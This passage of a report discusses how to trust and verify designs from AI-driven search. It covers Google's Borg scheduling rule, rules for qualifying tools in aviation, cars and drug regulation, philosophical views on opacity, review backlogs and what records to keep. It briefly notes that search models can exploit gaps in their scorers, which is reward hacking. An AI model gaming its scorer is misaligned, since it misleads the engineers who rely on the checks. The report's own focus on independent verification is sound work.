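Finally, she lists the changes that would make her check the design again, such as new types of machine, a different mix of jobs or a new compiler. The evidence for the design came from the earlier conditions and may not apply to the new ones.

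### Google's scheduling rule

The rule that AlphaEvolve found for Borg shows how a company made this decision. For each machine that could run a job, let c be the share of its free processing power that the job would take and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores, subject to its other objectives.

For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 1/2 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has m = 1/10 and scores −5.8. On the second machine, the job would leave 72 gigabytes of memory but only 2 processors free, so much of that memory might go unused. The last two terms penalise this imbalance, because their sum is smallest when c and m are equal. An engineer can also see that the formula divides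 by zero if a job requests no memory, and can check that Borg never sends it such a job.

Google says that it scored candidate rules in a simulator based on past snapshots of its data centres, then tested the rule the search returned on recent workloads that the search had not seen. The rule did better than the one in use, so Google deployed it throughout its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of computing resources. Later measurements agreed with the simulator. In its account, Google does not mention a trial on part of the fleet or give a margin of error for the 0.7%.

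The risk was limited because Borg itself determines which machines have room for a job, and the rule only ranks those machines. Even before any monitoring started, a bad rule could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine without enough memory.

Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to do the scheduling. Google says AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, and Google DeepMind also says readable code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. When jobs pile up on one machine, an engineer can calculate that machine's score by hand and see which term is responsible. Google has not published the comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much performance, if any, it would have had to give up for readability.

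### How safety rules treat design tools

Regulated industries have long had to decide how far to trust a tool that produces or checks designs. In aviation, the standard DO-330 covers tool qualification, the work of showing that people can rely on a software tool's output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper by a user group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a company must qualify a tool that replaces a required step unless someone independently verifies the tool's output. Aerospace projects typically do not qualify their compilers, for example, because they test the compiled program anyway.

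The amount of work depends on how much harm the tool could do. A code generator for the most critical software must meet 76 objectives if nobody reviews the code it generates. A tool that only checks a design can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so it usually has to meet only 14, none of which concern how its developers built it.

A search built on a language model is hard to qualify, but the operator can verify the designs it returns instead. If a program does the verifying in place of engineers, she may have to qualify that program, but a short checker is far more practical to qualify than the search.

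Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, every piece of the most critical code must trace back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against the program even if it works. An evolved program with leftover lines from early in the search could pass every test and still break this rule.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, rates a tool on whether a malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one, and on how likely the development process is to prevent or catch the malfunction. If the process is very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. Established tools also need this scrutiny. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) cites a study that found 11 new bugs by comparing several ways of generating code from Simulink,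 a widely used design program. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

The US drug regulator starts from the decision that a model's output will support. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for establishing whether an AI model's output is credible. The company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. It plans the checks, carries them out, documents the results and judges whether the model is adequate for its role. Independent evidence has much the same effect as in aviation, because it makes the decision rely less on the model.

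An operator searching for new drugs may not need this framework, because the FDA guidance excludes drug discovery, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A search that proposes a molecule is therefore outside its scope, but a model that supplies safety data for the drug application could fall within it. The guidance is still a draft, which FDA marks as non-binding and "Not for implementation".

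Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, keeps DO-330's principle for AI. Its paper for a September 2026 conference says that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification" (EASA, 2026). If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This approach focuses less on the model than the FDA's draft does, and more on how the output is verified and used.

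EASA's detailed texts are also unfinished. It proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to EASA, the latest version of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, was open for comment until 12 August 2026. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An ordinary circuit or program contains no machine learning even if a language model helped to find it, so the rules on tools matter more for most operators in this position.

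### Trust without understanding

These rules allow people to use a tool they do not understand if they can verify its output. Philosophers disagree about whether reliability is enough when people cannot verify everything.

Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulation in 2009, called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know everything that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if someone like her could never know all of it. A short evolutionary run with readable edits may be opaque only until somebody has time to study it. The billions of weights in the language model that wrote the edits are more likely to be essentially opaque.

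Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in trusting an essentially opaque simulation if the process behind it is reliable. They named four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Medicine offers some support for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and Alex John London used this example in 2019 to argue that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation.

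Theories of this kind don't specify which process has to be reliable. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this old objection in 1998 as the generality problem. The same antenna can be described as the product of "evolutionary search", "this program with this simulator" or "this program applied to antennas of this size", and each description can have a different success rate. The operator faces the same problem whenever she wants to extend test results to new cases.

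Inkeri Koskinen raised a different objection in 2024, that scientists who depend on work they cannot check themselves usually trust a colleague who can answer for it, and a computer program cannot. This is a good reason to name a person who accepts each design, though it does not show that reliable programs give wrong results. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin had questioned the use of opaque models for serious decisions, since readable ones often perform just as well. The Borg rule fits her argument, but the layouts of Sengupta's group may not if he is right that they can work better than designs people understand.

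Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that opacity does little harm when a system only suggests ideas and people justify them by other means. One of his examples comes from knot theory. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry, and found that three measurements mattered most. Mathematicians turned this into a conjecture, which agreed with several large data sets but turned out to be false. They then corrected it and proved the new version with a proof that does not depend on the network.

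Duede's argument relies on a distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it, which philosophers have questioned since Thomas Kuhn in the 1960s. The distinction is harder to maintain when checks are expensive. If a search proposes 10,000 molecules and a laboratory can test only 20, the choice of those 20 depends on the search being reliable, and the laboratory may never test a good molecule among the rest.

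Duede's position is enough for the 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, because the distances justify the result without anyone having to trust AlphaEvolve. The Borg rule needs a position closer to Durán and Formanek's, since no calculation can show that it will suit next year's jobs. An engineer can at least read the rule and judge which changes in the workload would affect it. For an opaque radio chip, she has only the measurements and her judgement of how similar the new conditions are to those of the tests.

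### Whether a track record carries over

A search that has returned many good designs seems to deserve more trust when it returns another. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had become "a core component of our infrastructure". Brian Neff, an engineer at the instrument maker Liquid Instruments, told EEWorld that AI-generated systems should earn confidence as a new engineer does, being checked closely at first and less after thousands of successes. His suggestion is reasonable, though his company sells such a system.

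The comparison is imperfect because an engineer with ten years of good work remains the same person, whereas a search may later use a different language model. In the IBM audit, changing the model changed which exploits appeared. A more capable model may also find a gap in the scorer that earlier models missed, so even an unchanged scorer can become less reliable.

Zietsman describes three cases for reusing a tool's earlier qualification under DO-330, aviation's rules for tools. If the tool, its version, its requirements and its environment are all the same, the qualification stands. If only the environment has changed, the company must show that the new one is equivalent to the old. If the tool has changed, the company must analyse the change and requalify whatever it affects. This can be a heavy burden for tools under active development. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches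 software for errors, warns that each release that changes the program's capabilities may require requalification.

ISO 26262 also accepts past use of a tool as evidence, but only for the same version, used for comparable purposes in a comparable environment. By the same test, the operator's record with one language model, scorer and kind of problem is evidence only about that combination. If she changes any of these, she can rerun the search on old problems whose answers she knows, try her worthless candidates on the scorer again, and return to a smaller first release. Neff did the first of these checks when his company built its tool. He asked it for a data buffer he had already designed, so he could judge the result.

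The acceptance test keeps more of its value than the search's record does, since an exact check does not depend on the search.

### When designs arrive faster than reviews

Neff warns that if engineers generate designs ten times faster but verify them as before, verification becomes the bottleneck or gets worse. Engineers at the payments company Klarna told Google Cloud that AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs for them in three weeks. One engineer would need about 75 working weeks to read them all at half an hour each.

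Engineers only need to review the designs that searches return, but even those can be too many. Suppose searches return ten designs a week and the engineers can review five. After 12 weeks, 60 designs are waiting, and the newest will wait 12 weeks for review. Reviewing each design faster can leave the team worse off. Suppose 10% of the designs are faulty, and a two-day review catches 90% of the faults while a one-day review catches 60%. The team has 100 days, and the original gain of 1 million and loss of 20 million still apply.

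| Review | Designs reviewed | Sound designs released | Faulty designs released, on average | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 50 | 45 | 0.5 | 35 million |
| One day | 100 | 90 | 4 | 10 million |

In this invented example, the faster reviews let through twice as many sound designs and eight times as many faulty ones, which shows why the number of designs released is a poor measure of a review team.

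She can hand some of the work to language models, as Lange and colleagues did with their kernel reviewers, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. Among the larger, more accurate models, errors were highly correlated even between models from different companies. A reviewer model may therefore miss a mistake that the search's model made. Tan also reviews research which found that people, both experts and beginners, over-rely on automated advice, and that training alone does not prevent this.

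A better approach is to check each part of the design in the way that suits it. Tan's wing-spar study divided the work into 17 units. An AI-generated program for the shape had to pass 23 automatic checks, and it passed them all the first time. Established software did the stress calculations without AI, and engineers judged what the automatic checks could not settle. This is one small case, run by the framework's own author, and Tan does not claim that it saved time.

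Where automatic checks are not enough, the operator can rank the designs by expected gain per hour of review and discard those whose gain would not justify the time. She can also ask for fewer designs, since one program with a proof may be more useful to her than 50 without.

The calculation should also include the time people spend preparing for a search. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But the mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues followed spent significant effort over many months before their constraints and scores worked well. The saving is likely to be larger when an engineer repeats a task with the same scorer.

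### Records to keep

If a design fails two years after its release, whoever investigates will need to know what the team checked and under which conditions. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) recommends that design tools themselves produce evidence that people can export, including links from requirements to tests. The operator should keep:

- the specification and the acceptance test, with the date of and reason for every change;
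- the scorer's code, along with every exploit found in it;
- the search settings, the name and version of any language model, the computing used and the number of runs, including failed ones;
- the exact file of the returned candidate and a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file) that would reveal any later change;
- certificates and proofs, with the version of the checker and instructions for running it;
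- test data and results, each use of the held-out cases, and the baseline's results under the same conditions;
- for a physical design, the units measured, the instruments and the conditions;
- the proposed explanation and the predictions that tested it;
- the name of the person who accepted the design, with the estimated gain, loss and confidence;
- the release stages, stopping conditions, incidents and changes that require a new check.

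The record of the decision should also say what the evidence has not established. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes stating the claim that the evidence supports next to a stronger claim that it does not. For the Borg rule, the supported claim might be "recovers 0.7% of computing resources on the present workload" and the unsupported one "will recover 0.7% on any workload". If both are in the summary, a manager who reads nothing else will still see them.

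Settings and random seeds may not be enough to repeat a search, because companies withdraw old language models and a new one will write different programs. The candidate, the checker and the test data do not depend on those companies, so if the operator keeps them in a form that still runs, someone else can repeat the checks even after the search can no longer be repeated.
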